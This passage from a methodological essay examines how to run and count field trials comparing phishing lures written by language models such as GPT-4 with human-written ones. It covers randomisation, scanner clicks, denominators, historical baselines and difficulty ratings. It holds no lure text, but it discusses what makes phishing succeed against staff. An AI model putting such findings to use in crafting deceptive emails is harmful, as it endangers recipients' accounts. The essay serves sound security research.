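How a warning to every arm affects the comparison depends on the share of would-be clickers who still click on each lure:

measured ratio = true ratio × (share still clicking on the model's lure ÷ share still clicking on the human lure)

The "true ratio" is the model's click rate divided by the human click rate when no recipient has been warned. If the two shares are equal, they cancel out. The table shows invented cases, with click rates calculated over messages delivered.

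| What the warning does | Human lure | Model's lure | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 10 points |
| Stops a fifth of clicks in both arms | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Removes 4 points from both arms | 6% | 16% | 2.7 | 10 points |
| Stops half the human lure's clicks and a tenth of the model's | 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |

Even a warning that affects both arms "equally" preserves either the ratio or the difference between their click rates, but not both. Researchers should therefore choose which one to report before they see the results.

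The worry in the last row is realistic. The final lure in Baillon and colleagues' experiment contained deliberate flaws, such as a misspelt sender address, and anyone who followed the advice in the infographics should have recognised it. Such a lesson may do little against a fluent email with no obvious mistakes. If the human arm uses a clumsy template and the model writes well, the lesson will make the model's advantage look larger than it would among untrained people. The Dutch experiment can't test this, because everyone received the same final lure.

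Czybik and colleagues expect personalisation to have an even greater effect without a briefing, with less training and with stronger models. Stronger models could well increase the effect, but removing the briefing might reduce it if the briefing had mainly protected staff against the familiar password reset.

The safest solution is to randomise the warning too, giving it to half of each arm so the researchers can see whether it changes the comparison. Where a staff council insists on telling everyone, the researchers can announce only that a test will take place in the coming months, without explaining what to look for. They could also vary the delay at random, so that some people receive their lure a week after the announcement and others two months after it. If the gap between the human and model-written lures stays the same as the warning's effect fades, the warning probably didn't cause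 it.

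## Sending test lures and counting what recipients do

A trial of AI-written phishing can run inside an organisation's existing awareness programme, which supplies the software, the authority to send fake messages and a security team that can stop the exercise. The programme is mainly meant to teach people, so a rough count is enough for its purposes. But a trial compares arms whose click rates may differ by only one or two percentage points, so small faults in sending and counting can decide the result.

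### Listing and assigning people

The security team starts with a list of staff and should remove accounts that nobody reads before it assigns anyone to an arm. Some belong to people who have left or to temporary workers whose contracts have ended, and others belong to a printer or a booking system. Nobody will click a lure sent to these accounts, so each one left on the list lowers the measured click rate.

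Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre, that compared several kinds of phishing training with no training. They used personnel records to drop anyone who was not an active, full-time employee in a given month. They also dropped accounts that the hospital had never enrolled in its annual security course, which removed service accounts, and people who never logged in to their email during the study. That left 19,789 employees. A one-week trial should use logins from the month before, so that the lures cannot affect who is counted.

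Researchers should then randomly assign people to arms within each department or job type, rather than across the whole list. Suppose 40 people work in payroll and are unusually likely to click on a message about salaries. If 26 of them land in one arm, that arm gets extra clicks regardless of who wrote its lure. Assigning 20 to each arm prevents this. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, balanced departments this way at an American financial technology company, where 12,511 employees completed a training experiment and received one test lure each.

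### Sending every arm the same way

Lures from all arms should go out over the same hours and days, shuffled together. If the human-written lures go out on Monday and the model's on Thursday, a public holiday or a news story about a hacked bank can affect only one arm. The security team that worked with Bethany and colleagues normally sends its test lures during working hours over one to three days, to employees in random order.

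The organisation's security team also has to let the test messages through its mail filter and check that they reach every arm of the study. UC San Diego Health had split its untrained control group into four cohorts, and in each of two months a faulty setting quarantined nearly all the test emails for one cohort. Ho and colleagues excluded the affected cohorts for those months.

Untrained employees could have looked less likely to click than trained ones if they had missed the error. If 10% of each cohort would normally have clicked, losing one cohort's emails would have cut the control group's measured click rate to 7.5% for the month. That 2.5-point drop is larger than the average effect of the training, which lowered click rates by only 1.7 points.

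The arms should also share a sending domain, a link format and a landing page, unless the trial tests one of these. Otherwise security software may treat the arms differently, and a convincing login page in one arm could collect more passwords regardless of who wrote the email.

The software should record when each message arrives and the time of every image load, link visit, form submission and report. It should also record the network address of each visit, because researchers may need it to identify automated clicks.

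### What clickers see, and when the count ends

In ordinary awareness training, people who click see a page that explains the test. This is fair to them, but it reveals the test before other recipients have read their lures. In the control group at UC San Diego Health, clickers saw only a "page not found" error. This keeps the test secret for longer, but it teaches nothing and may prompt people to try the link again or call the help desk.

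When each person gets one lure and all the lures go out within a day, a teaching page probably distorts the count only a little. If sending takes weeks, an error page followed by a full explanation at the end is easier to justify. In either case, every arm needs the same page.

The debriefing should reach everyone, including people who deleted the message. UC San Diego Health explained the exercise only through its training pages, so employees who never clicked learned nothing from it. Researchers should also set the closing time for the count in advance, so that they can't stop when the results happen to favour one arm.

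### When colleagues warn one another

Random assignment within departments puts people who sit side by side and talk to each other into different arms, so one arm can warn the other about a lure. Rozema and Davis measured how quickly employees reported test lures to the security team. Half of the reports came within 21 minutes of the launch and 90% within 18.8 hours. Of 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked. These reports went to the security team, not to colleagues, but someone who has just recognised a fake can warn a colleague equally fast.

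A general warning, such as "there's a phishing test today", makes everyone more careful, while a specific one, such as "ignore the email about parking fines", protects people only from that lure. If hundreds of people receive the same human-written text but the model writes each recipient a different one, a specific warning about the shared text can protect many colleagues, while one about a tailored message helps few. Such warnings would then lower the click rate for the human-written text more and make the model look more effective than it is.

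Sending all the lures within a few hours gives recipients less time to warn each other, and using several human-written texts makes each warning less useful. Randomising whole work units, as the Dutch ministry experiment did, also helps, but it requires more participants because people in the same unit tend to behave alike.

The help desk can contaminate a trial much faster than gossip can. The university in Bethany and colleagues' trial does not tell its help desk when test lures will go out, so that the staff respond as they would to a real attack. This is good practice for the help desk but risky when comparing lures, because if the staff delete the most-reported lure from every inbox, or email everyone about it, they cut that arm short. At least one person with authority over the help desk should know the schedule and be able to prevent this. If a warning goes out anyway, researchers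 who know exactly when it was sent can still compare the clicks that came before it.

### Opens that nobody made

Campaign software infers that an email was opened when its images load, so it misses readers whose mail programs block images. It can also record false opens when security tools load the images, according to Insider One's *Email Bot Clicks*, a help page from a marketing platform.

These errors can cancel out in the total and still leave the log wrong about who read the message. Suppose 500 of 1,000 recipients read a message, but 200 of them use mail programs that block images, and security software loads the images in 200 messages that nobody reads. The log then shows the right total of 500 opens, but 200 of them are false and 200 real readers are missing.

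Blocked images also leave some recipients recorded as having clicked without opening the message. Software can correct these records by counting every click as an open, but then a lure that attracts more clicks automatically gains more opens.

### Clicks by security software

Security software follows links to check where they lead, and the test's server logs each visit as a click. Fortra, a security company, lists other causes of false clicks, including antivirus programs, phones that preview links, and forwarded messages that another mail server scans. A careful employee who forwards a suspicious email to the help desk could therefore be counted as having fallen for it.

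Some false clicks are obvious. *Identify and Address False Positives*, a help page from the training company KnowBe4, advises customers to suspect them when a campaign's click rate is 100% or when clicks come from network addresses outside the organisation. A scanner that follows only a few links in every hundred is harder to notice because the resulting click rate looks ordinary.

If scanners and people follow links independently, the logged click rate is:

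observed rate = *p* + *s* − *p* × *s*

Here *p* is the share of recipients who click and *s* is the share of messages in which a scanner follows the link. The last term avoids counting a message twice when both happen. The table shows an invented trial, with each rate given as a share of messages delivered.

| Situation | Human lure | Model's lure | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's clicks only | 4.0% | 6.0% | 1.50 | 2.0 points |
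| Scanners follow 3% of links in both arms | 6.9% | 8.8% | 1.28 | 1.9 points |
| Scanners follow 3% in the human arm and 1% in the model's | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.01 | 0.1 points |

When scanners follow links equally often in both arms, the difference between the arms hardly changes, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.28. The model then appears to get 28% more clicks instead of 50% more. When scanners follow more links in one arm, the difference is wrong too, and in the last row the model's advantage disappears.

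Rozema and Davis acknowledge that scanners may have added clicks to their data, but argue that their large sample and balanced groups limit the distortion. Balance does keep those clicks from distorting the difference between groups. But a larger sample only reduces the effect of chance, so the ratio in the second row would still be 1.28 with a million recipients.

Researchers can remove many false clicks afterwards. During two early months at UC San Diego Health, a wrong setting let Microsoft's software follow links in some campaigns, so Ho and colleagues deleted every click from a Microsoft network. They kept any click the employee had also made on the same email. Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations, recommends adding an invisible link, so that any visit to it reveals a scanner. It also suggests flagging clicks from unexpected places, such as an American IP address for an employee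 in London. That rule could also delete real clicks, because many companies route their employees' traffic through another country. Researchers should choose their rule before they compare the arms.

Another option is to send each arm's lures to a few hundred mailboxes that nobody reads. Any clicks there must come from software, which gives an estimate of *s*, and the formula can then be turned round:

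*p* = (observed rate − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Changes in filtering can also make old and new click rates impossible to compare directly. On 4 March 2026, SoSafe, another simulation provider, began excluding clicks from one Microsoft link scanner and told customers that their click rates might look lower. A company's click rate could therefore have fallen that spring without any change in how its staff behaved.

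### Messages sent, delivered or opened

Even with every false click removed, the result can depend on whether clicks are divided by all recipients or only by those who opened the message. One lure theme in Bethany and colleagues' trial was a fake job offer. The human version went to 1,520 people, of whom 831 opened it and 68 clicked. The model's version went to 1,508, of whom 715 opened it and 73 clicked. The model's click rate was 1.08 times the human one over all recipients (4.8% against 4.5%) and 1.25 times over opened messages (10.2% against 8.2%). Chance could explain either gap, but a report that gave only the second ratio would make the model look much more capable.

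In other cases the choice decides which arm wins. In this invented trial, each arm consists of 1,000 messages.

| | Human lure | Model's lure | Higher click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 980 | 800 | |
| Opened | 490 | 480 | |
| Clicked | 49 | 44 | |
| Clicks over messages sent | 4.9% | 4.4% | Human |
| Clicks over messages delivered | 5.0% | 5.5% | Model |
| Clicks over messages opened | 10.0% | 9.2% | Human |

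The safest main result is the click rate among everyone randomly assigned to an arm, provided that the researchers removed dead accounts first. Those groups are comparable because the lures had no influence on who was in each group. The click rate among delivered messages is a useful second figure, and the two rates will be close if nearly every message arrives.

When many more messages go missing in one arm, as in this example, neither figure can be trusted until the researchers find out why. If a server failed at random, dividing by deliveries corrects the problem. But if a filter stopped the model's lures mostly in cautious departments with strict settings, the people who received them were easier to fool. The researchers may need to send that part of the trial again. Delivery also varied between arms at TU Braunschweig, from 80% to 99%.

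Dividing by opens causes a more basic problem, because people see the sender and subject line before they decide whether to open a message. If these differ between arms, the people who open the message also differ, so random assignment no longer balances the groups being compared.

Suppose each arm contains 200 trusting people and 800 wary ones, and both arms receive the same email except for the subject line. Among those who open it, 20% of the trusting people and 5% of the wary ones click. A plain subject line gets half of each group to open the email. A lurid one still gets half of the trusting people to open it but puts off most of the wary ones.

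| Subject line | Trusting people who open | Wary people who open | Clicks | Over messages sent | Over messages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 400 | 40 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Lurid | 100 | 100 | 25 | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The lurid version tricks fewer people, but its click rate among opened messages is more than 50% higher. Both versions have the same text, yet someone who saw only that rate would conclude that the lurid version's text was more persuasive.

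To compare only the bodies of two emails, researchers should give both the same sender and subject line, and the same opening words if the inbox shows a preview. The body then can't affect who opens the email, so dividing clicks by opens is a fair comparison, apart from tracking errors. In the job-offer test, 55% of recipients opened the human version and 47% opened the model's, a gap too large to be due to chance. Either people saw something different before they opened the emails or the tracking worked differently in the two arms, so the ratio of 1.25 may not reflect the writing at all.

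### Password entry and reports

Password entry is closer to the harm than a click is, and scanners distort the count less because they follow links but rarely fill in forms. However, people enter passwords less often than they click, so a trial needs more people to detect a difference.

Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) reports that 5.42% of recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password in Fortra's simulations, which covered 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of the people who clicked then entered data.

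The two measures can also rank lures differently. GPT-4's job offer drew slightly more clicks than the human version, but fewer people entered data (14 compared with 18). These numbers are too small to establish that the ranking really reverses, but they show why a trial should name its main outcome in advance.

Organisations should not store the passwords that people type, and the university in that trial did not. Without a stored copy, nobody can tell a real password from a made-up one, so a suspicious employee who types nonsense to see what happens counts as a victim.

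The number of staff who report a test lure indicates how well the organisation can defend itself. Sophos, a security company, uses it as its main measure and considers the number who click largely irrelevant in a real attack. The attacker may need only one stolen password, and one early report may be enough for the defenders.

But reporting rates depend heavily on the workplace. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 192,840 test messages sent to staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them and reported 5.62%. In Fortra's data, the reporting rate was 10.5%, about twice the click rate. Such a gap can arise partly because the report button is easier to find in some workplaces than in others. Rozema and Davis point out that calls to the help desk may also go uncounted. CREST, a British research centre that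 studies security threats, warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting. A trial arm with more clicks could then have fewer reports partly because the people who clicked kept quiet.

One person can both click and report, so the click and report rates alone don't show how many people did both. Hydari and colleagues therefore count people who reported without clicking as a separate outcome. A trial could publish how many people in each arm only clicked, only reported, did both or did neither.

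Rozema and Davis also subtract the time of the first report from the time of the first click, so a positive result means the security team was warned before anyone clicked. This measure works best when the groups are the same size, because the first click and the first report both tend to come sooner in a bigger group. But their untrained group had 462 people, and each trained group had about 6,000.

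### The analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks

In September 2026, a trade press article, *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026), covered an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supported measuring leaked credentials and reports as well as clicks. The analysis was published in *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations.

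Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* reports that the company sent 2,473,158 simulations to 1,288 organisations over twelve months, but it draws its findings only from the 648 organisations with a complete record, which had 123,692 users. The analysis of how behaviour changed over the year used 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of the total (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*), so the total reflects the company's activity more than its evidence.

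Pistachio's main argument is that a falling click rate may only mean that staff have learned to recognise the same few templates. It recommends looking at clicks, leaked credentials and reports together, and accounting for the difficulty of the tests. This advice is sensible but doesn't depend on the data.

The evidence that staff became more vigilant is weaker. Clicks peaked about six months into the programme, when the tests were hardest and most frequent. By twelve months, clicks had fallen by 27%, credential leaks by 41% and reports by 19%. Reports per click rose from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at twelve, which Pistachio presents as a shift towards vigilance. But in the second half of the year people reported less, and the ratio improved because clicks fell faster.

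The average number of tests per person also fell by a fifth over those six months, from 3.5 to 2.8. If the percentages are per person rather than per message, the drop in tests alone could explain the whole fall in reports and most of the fall in clicks. Pogorelec adds that the groups at each stage overlapped but were not identical, so some of the change may come from comparing different people.

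Several of the report's figures also give the share of people who clicked at least once in a year, which ranged from 26% in design departments to 41% in construction. This share grows as people receive more tests. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, but after eight months 56% had clicked at least once. If each employee had a constant 10% chance of clicking on each of eight lures, 57% would click at least once, which is close to the actual figure. Using a cumulative figure as the human baseline for a trial that sends each person one lure would set the baseline several times too high.

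## Whether an existing click rate can replace a control arm

A trial that used an organisation's past click rate as the human baseline could send the model's lures to everybody, and nobody would have to write new human ones. An organisation without records could use the industry averages that training companies publish. Both would be historical controls, which work only if human-written lures would get roughly the same click rate in the trial as they did in the earlier data.

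### One result and three baselines

In 2023 a team at IBM led by Stephanie Carruthers, who tests companies' defences by trying to trick their staff, compared a phishing email written by ChatGPT with one the team wrote, at a global healthcare company based in Canada. ChatGPT's email posed as a message from a human resources manager about career advancement. The team's email addressed employees by name and invited them to a survey about a real wellness programme. According to VentureBeat, each email went to 800 employees, and ChatGPT's took five minutes to produce, while the team's took about 16 hours.

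The model's email had a click rate of 11%, and the human's had one of 14%. TechRepublic (2023) also gives two averages that could have served as historical controls.

| Human baseline | Click rate | How the model's 11% compares |
|---|---|---|
| The team's email in the same trial | 14% | 21% lower |
| The company's average in its own tests | 8% | 38% higher |
| The IBM team's average in its tests | 18% | 39% lower |

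The company's average comes from the employees in the trial, but the lures were weaker. TechRepublic attributes the low rate to the monthly tests, which used templates rather than custom emails. The IBM average presumably comes from lures of about the right quality, but they were sent to employees at other companies. Two more organisations had planned to take part in the trial but withdrew because their security chiefs feared the emails would work too well, so the company that stayed may have had unusually careful staff.

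Neither article says whether the rates are over messages sent, delivered or opened, and the three baselines may not even use the same denominator.

The comparison within the trial has weaknesses too. The two emails had different themes and subject lines, and with 800 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in click rates runs from just below zero to about 6 percentage points. Employees also reported the model's email more often (59% against 51%). A result from a 2023 model is weak evidence about current models, but the same choice of baseline would change the conclusion about any of them.

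### How much the lure matters

The experiment at UC San Diego Health gives the clearest evidence on lures, because Ho and colleagues randomly assigned each employee to one of four sequences of monthly test messages, drawn from ten lures. The click rate per message sent ranged from 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password to 30.8% for a change in vacation policy. Even lures about staff benefits differed widely, as a message about enrolling in a benefits plan got only 7.6%, far below the vacation notice. The range was just as wide in the untrained control group, so training doesn't explain it.

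If a hospital used the password lure's click rate as its human baseline and asked a model to write a lure about vacations, the model could appear 17 times as effective even if it wrote no better than the person who wrote the original vacation lure. Two of the study's authors wrote "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" in the slides for a Black Hat talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*.

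*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range. The researchers sent over 13,000 test messages during 2024 to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by one European group. They counted any unsafe action, whether a click, a download or a submitted form. Of the 31 lures, a fake notification from the task tracker Jira had the highest rate, at 36.0%, and two lures drew no unsafe actions. The researchers had split the staff into 30 groups of about 43 people and sent each of these three lures to only one or two groups, so these extremes come from small samples. But among the six lures sent to at least 20 groups, the rate still varied from 1.8% to 10.8%.

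Averaging over many lures hides this variation. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed some 14,000 employees of one organisation for 15 months, during which each received eight test emails. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (2025), by Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, gives that study's average click rate as 5.67%. The click rate in a new trial with one or two lures need not be close to such an average, whether a person or a language model writes them.

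### Organisations, seasons and people

Braun and colleagues analysed 96 campaigns at 36 organisations, nearly all in German-speaking countries. The data came from AWARE7, a security company that employs two of them. Recipients clicked on 8.9% of the 68,742 messages delivered. The rate was 7% in manufacturing, 8% in ordinary services and 13% in knowledge-based work such as consulting and education. By department, it was 7% in finance and administration and 14% in sales and marketing, whose staff must handle emails from strangers. The sales and marketing rate comes from only 562 messages.

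The differences in click rates between sectors partly reflect different lures, since the organisations chose their own campaigns. They are therefore poor estimates of how gullible people in each sector are, but a historical click rate used as a control would include the effects of both the lure and the sector.

Click rates also change within the same workforce. In the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, unsafe actions fell from 8.5% of messages in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. Most staff take holidays in July and August, so many summer messages went unread. New employees joined mainly in May and around the end of summer. During those intakes they made up less than a tenth of the workforce but took about a quarter of the unsafe actions, making them roughly three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for a lure.

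The researchers attribute the fall over the year to mandatory training, but they had no untrained group, and the other field experiments found different effects. Training lowered click rates slightly at UC San Diego Health. In the study by Lain and his co-authors, people who received training did worse than those who had none, and Rozema and Davis found no reliable effect. An organisation that has trained its staff since its last campaign therefore has no established factor for correcting the old rate.

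A person's past clicks also matter. Hydari and colleagues tracked 19,341 university employees through 17 campaigns, of which the average employee received ten. Each campaign used a different lure, from fake order confirmations to a colleague's plea for help. The overall click rate was 12.47%, but employees clicked on 20.0% of messages when they had clicked on the previous one and 9.3% when they had not.

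The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking comes from stable differences between employees. People who clicked were nearly 11 percentage points more likely to click next time than people who didn't. After adjusting for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers estimate that a click itself raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 points. The overall click rate therefore depends on who is on the mailing list, and it can shift when a few dozen habitual clickers leave.

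The same figures imply that employees clicked far more often on their first test message than on later ones. The 20.0% and 9.3% rates exclude each employee's first message, and together they average less than 11%. For the overall rate to reach 12.47%, employees must have clicked on at least 28% of first messages. Inexperience probably explains some of this, although the earliest lures, fake order confirmations, may simply have been tempting. A baseline from an organisation's first campaign could therefore be far too high for staff who have since seen ten more.

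| What varied | Where | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | Ho and colleagues | 1.8% | 30.8% | 17 |
| Lure theme | Braun and colleagues | 3.3% (compromised account) | 12.5% (limited offer) | 3.8 |
| Month | Tóth and colleagues | 2.8% (August) | 8.5% (January) | 3.0 |
| Employee's last response | Hydari and colleagues | 9.3% (no click) | 20.0% (click) | 2.2 |
| Department | Braun and colleagues | 6.6% (finance and administration) | 13.7% (sales and marketing) | 2.1 |
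| Sector | Braun and colleagues | 6.9% (manufacturing) | 12.9% (knowledge-based work) | 1.9 |

The ratios can't be multiplied together because their causes overlap. Still, each is large enough to produce a false doubling of the click rate or hide a real one, and a doubling would be a major finding in a trial of AI-written phishing.

### What a change in the baseline does to the result

When a trial uses an old rate, any change in the human rate since then goes straight into the comparison:

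apparent ratio = true ratio × (human rate now ÷ human rate on record)

Suppose a company in the European group had recorded a click rate of 8.5% in January and tested a model's lure in the autumn, when human-written lures were getting 4.2%. If the model's lure were twice as effective as a human one, it would get 8.4%, and the model would seem to make no difference compared with the January rate.

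A historical control saves recipients because no one has to be assigned to a control arm. With 1,000 employees and click rates near 10%, two equal arms measure the difference in click rate between human-written and model-written lures to within about 3.7 points. Sending the model's lure to all 1,000 and treating the old rate as exact would appear to narrow that margin to 1.9 points. But the click rates of the generic campaigns that Braun and colleagues studied had a standard deviation of 6.2 points around an average of 7.2%, so an old rate can easily be wrong by far more than the apparent reduction in the margin. An organisation reluctant to assign half its staff to the control arm can assign a quarter, which widens the margin only from 3.7 points to 4.3.

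Researchers have to match the lure themes whether the control is concurrent or historical. With an old campaign, they could do this by asking the model to write on a theme the organisation has already used. The best historical control would also come from the same organisation, in the same month of the previous year, with the same rules for excluding scanner clicks. Even then, some staff would be new and others would remember the theme. An organisation able to send the model's version could usually send the old human-written one alongside it with very little extra work.

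### Why an industry average is worse

An industry average combines many organisations, and publishers combine them differently. Braun and colleagues compare their own rate of 8.9% with figures from three companies. KnowBe4 reports 33% for untrained users, SoSafe reports 31%, and StationX reports 18% for generic lures and 53% for spear phishing. Braun and colleagues suggest that companies selling phishing tests may benefit from publishing high rates.

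Tóth and colleagues used a different KnowBe4 figure as their benchmark, the 4.1% average for organisations with continuing training programmes. If a model's lure had a click rate of 11%, that would be nearly three times this average but a third of KnowBe4's average for untrained users. The group's own rate of 4.2% at the end of 2024 almost matches the benchmark, but this doesn't show that its staff were as careful as other companies' employees, because the lures were different.

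The method of averaging can matter as much as the choice of publisher. For lures that used details about the organisation, Braun and colleagues report a click rate of 10% when every message counts equally and 18% when every campaign does. The first figure is lower because the large campaigns had lower click rates. Both averages are correct, so comparing a model with "the industry average" could give different answers depending on which one is used.

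### How the Phish Scale rates a lure

If lures differ mainly in difficulty, adjusting existing click rates for difficulty might let them replace a control arm. The best-known measure of difficulty is the Phish Scale, which NIST (2023), the American standards institute, sets out in a guide for people who run phishing exercises. The scale rates how hard it is for a person to recognise a message as phishing, and NIST says its purpose is to give context to click and report rates.

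A rater first counts the cues that could give a phishing email away, such as errors in the text, and then judges premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the recipients' work and what they expect to receive. An unpaid invoice fits the work of an accounts department better than that of a laboratory, so the same email can be rated differently within one organisation. A table in Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* shows how the two judgements combine.

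| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Evidence on how well these ratings predict clicks is mixed. At the financial technology company where Rozema and Davis worked, the click rate rose from 7% for easy lures to 15% for hard ones. Braun and colleagues, who studied many organisations, found a less orderly pattern.

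| Difficulty | Messages delivered | Click rate over all messages | Average of the campaigns' click rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least difficult | 4,923 | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Moderately to least difficult | 9,879 | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Moderately difficult | 31,014 | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Very difficult | 20,134 | 11.4% | 14.8% |

The average click rate across campaigns rises steadily with difficulty, but the rate over all messages is lowest for moderately difficult lures. Six campaigns at a single organisation supplied 58% of the messages at that level, and clicks there had dropped considerably after its first four campaigns. One very large campaign supplied 70% of the messages at the top level. The column that weights campaigns equally is therefore the better guide to how click rates change with difficulty, but rates vary widely within each level. Very difficult campaigns averaged 14.8%, with a standard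 deviation of almost 10 points.

Braun and colleagues conclude that other features of a phishing email matter more than how hard it is to detect. Emails about a compromised account, for example, got few clicks although many people opened them, perhaps because alarming messages make people careful. The Phish Scale might not capture this effect because it rates how easily readers could spot the deception, not how much they want what the email offers, and even a convincing email can be too dull to click.

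Raters also disagree. Two people independently rated the campaigns, and their agreement was 0.65 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this substantial, and it is good enough for describing a training programme. But they acknowledge that people can count cues differently. A difference of one step on the rating scale could change an adjusted baseline considerably.

### Adjusting an old rate for difficulty

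The obvious way to correct an old click rate for a change in difficulty is to multiply it by the typical click rate at the new difficulty divided by the typical rate at the old one. Suppose a hospital's last human-written lure was among the least difficult, and people clicked on 5% of the messages delivered. A language model now writes a very difficult lure, which gets a 9% click rate. The published studies offer at least three corrections.

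| Source of the correction | Multiplier | Adjusted human baseline | How the model's 9% compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, all messages | 1.36 | 6.8% | 32% higher |
| Braun and colleagues, average of campaigns | 2.27 | 11.3% | 21% lower |
| Rozema and Davis, easy to hard | 2.14 | 10.7% | 16% lower |

The hospital can't tell from this whether the model did better or worse than a person would have. A study of its own staff with dozens of rated lures might give a better multiplier, but it would cost more than the control arm it was meant to replace.

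Even with better data, adjusting for a lure's difficulty would remove some of the advantage that the trial is supposed to measure, because part of that difficulty comes from the writing. A model that avoids spelling mistakes and awkward phrases leaves fewer cues, so its lure gets a higher difficulty rating. Adjusting for that rating raises the human baseline to what a person would have achieved with an equally clean message. Adjusting only for premise alignment avoids this problem if the researchers chose the theme, but not if the model did, because a well-aligned premise is then part of the model's performance.

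Difficulty ratings are more useful for planning a trial with a concurrent control. Researchers can rate the premises of the human-written and model-written lures to check that both sets suit the recipients equally well, without controlling how clumsy or polished each text is. They can also report the cue counts afterwards to help explain why one arm did better.

### What old click rates are good for

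An organisation can use its past click rates to plan a trial, because the number of recipients it needs depends on the click rate it expects in the human arm. Planning for a range of rates is safer than planning for a single figure, though the actual rate can still fall outside the range. Ho and colleagues chose their group sizes for control rates between 10% and 50%, but six of their ten lures had click rates below 10%. Records of lures with similar themes, sent in the last year or so and at the same time of year, would be a more realistic basis for the range than the average of every lure the organisation has sent.

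Researchers can also use old rates to catch mistakes while there is still time to correct them. If a company's human-written lures normally get 5–15% and the human arm of a trial gets 0.4%, the mail filter may have caught most of the messages. A rate of 60% would suggest that security software was following the links. Either result is a good reason to check the delivery and click logs before comparing the arms. The human email in IBM's trial passes this check. Its click rate was 14%, well above the company's average of 8%, but that is expected because professionals spent 16 hours writing it for people who usually receive templates.

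Comparison with earlier campaigns can also show that a trial's participants were unusual. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, the researchers' single email had a 54% click rate among university volunteers. No lure in the experiments by Ho or Tóth and their colleagues reached that rate among employees, and the ten exercises that NIST shows side by side in a presentation had click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%. The email may have been exceptionally good, or the volunteers may have been more willing to click because they had just signed up to receive emails. Until someone sends the same email to ordinary employees, 54% is a poor forecast of the click rate that either an expert or a model would achieve in a workplace.

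## Trials in which people and models wrote the same kinds of lure

If a person writes about passwords and a model writes about vacation policy, the trial mostly measures which topic staff prefer. Researchers can avoid this by giving both writers the same theme and sending both versions to randomly chosen members of the same workforce. Bethany and colleagues did this with the 9,129 employees of an American university and published counts for every email, so their results can show how much the theme matters compared with the writer.

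### Six emails at one university

The trial used three themes, all based on attacks that the university's security team had seen succeed. One was a request from the employee's own supervisor for details about professional development, another was a message from an official university address about an upcoming solar eclipse, and the third was a remote job offer from a colleague whom the recipient didn't know. A communications professional and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, each wrote one email per theme from the same instruction. Each employee received one of the six emails. The table shows percentages of messages sent.

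| Theme | Writer | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Professional | 1,541 | 955 (62.0%) | 334 (21.7%) | 164 (10.6%) |
| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 919 (61.7%) | 318 (21.3%) | 165 (11.1%) |
| Eclipse | Professional | 1,591 | 574 (36.1%) | 106 (6.7%) | 40 (2.5%) |
| Eclipse | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 597 (40.4%) | 153 (10.3%) | 62 (4.2%) |
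| Job offer | Professional | 1,520 | 831 (54.7%) | 68 (4.5%) | 18 (1.2%) |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 715 (47.4%) | 73 (4.8%) | 14 (0.9%) |
| All themes | Professional | 4,652 | 2,360 (50.7%) | 508 (10.9%) | 222 (4.8%) |
| All themes | GPT-4 | 4,477 | 2,231 (49.8%) | 544 (12.2%) | 241 (5.4%) |

The paper doesn't explain how the security team decided who got which email, but the sizes of the six groups differ by about as much as they would in a random draw.

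It is less clear when the emails were sent. The university's campaigns normally last one to three days, but the paper also mentions a 90-day period that matched the length of the exercise. An earlier version, *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), describes an 11-month study with a variety of templates. If the two versions of a theme went out weeks apart, the professional's email was not a concurrent control for GPT-4's. This would matter most for the eclipse theme, since interest in an eclipse probably grows as the date approaches.

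### Whether GPT-4 did better overall

GPT-4's lures had an overall click rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the professional's, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.5 points. The interval includes zero, so chance could explain the difference.

Even so, the paper's table of statistical tests marks the difference as significant. The test statistic is 1.84, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test for an advantage to the model would give 0.033. But the researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons, and 0.033 isn't significant after that correction, whether it covers all twelve comparisons in the table or only the four for clicks. The mark therefore looks like a mistake, though it matters little because the paper's discussion of the results doesn't rely on it.

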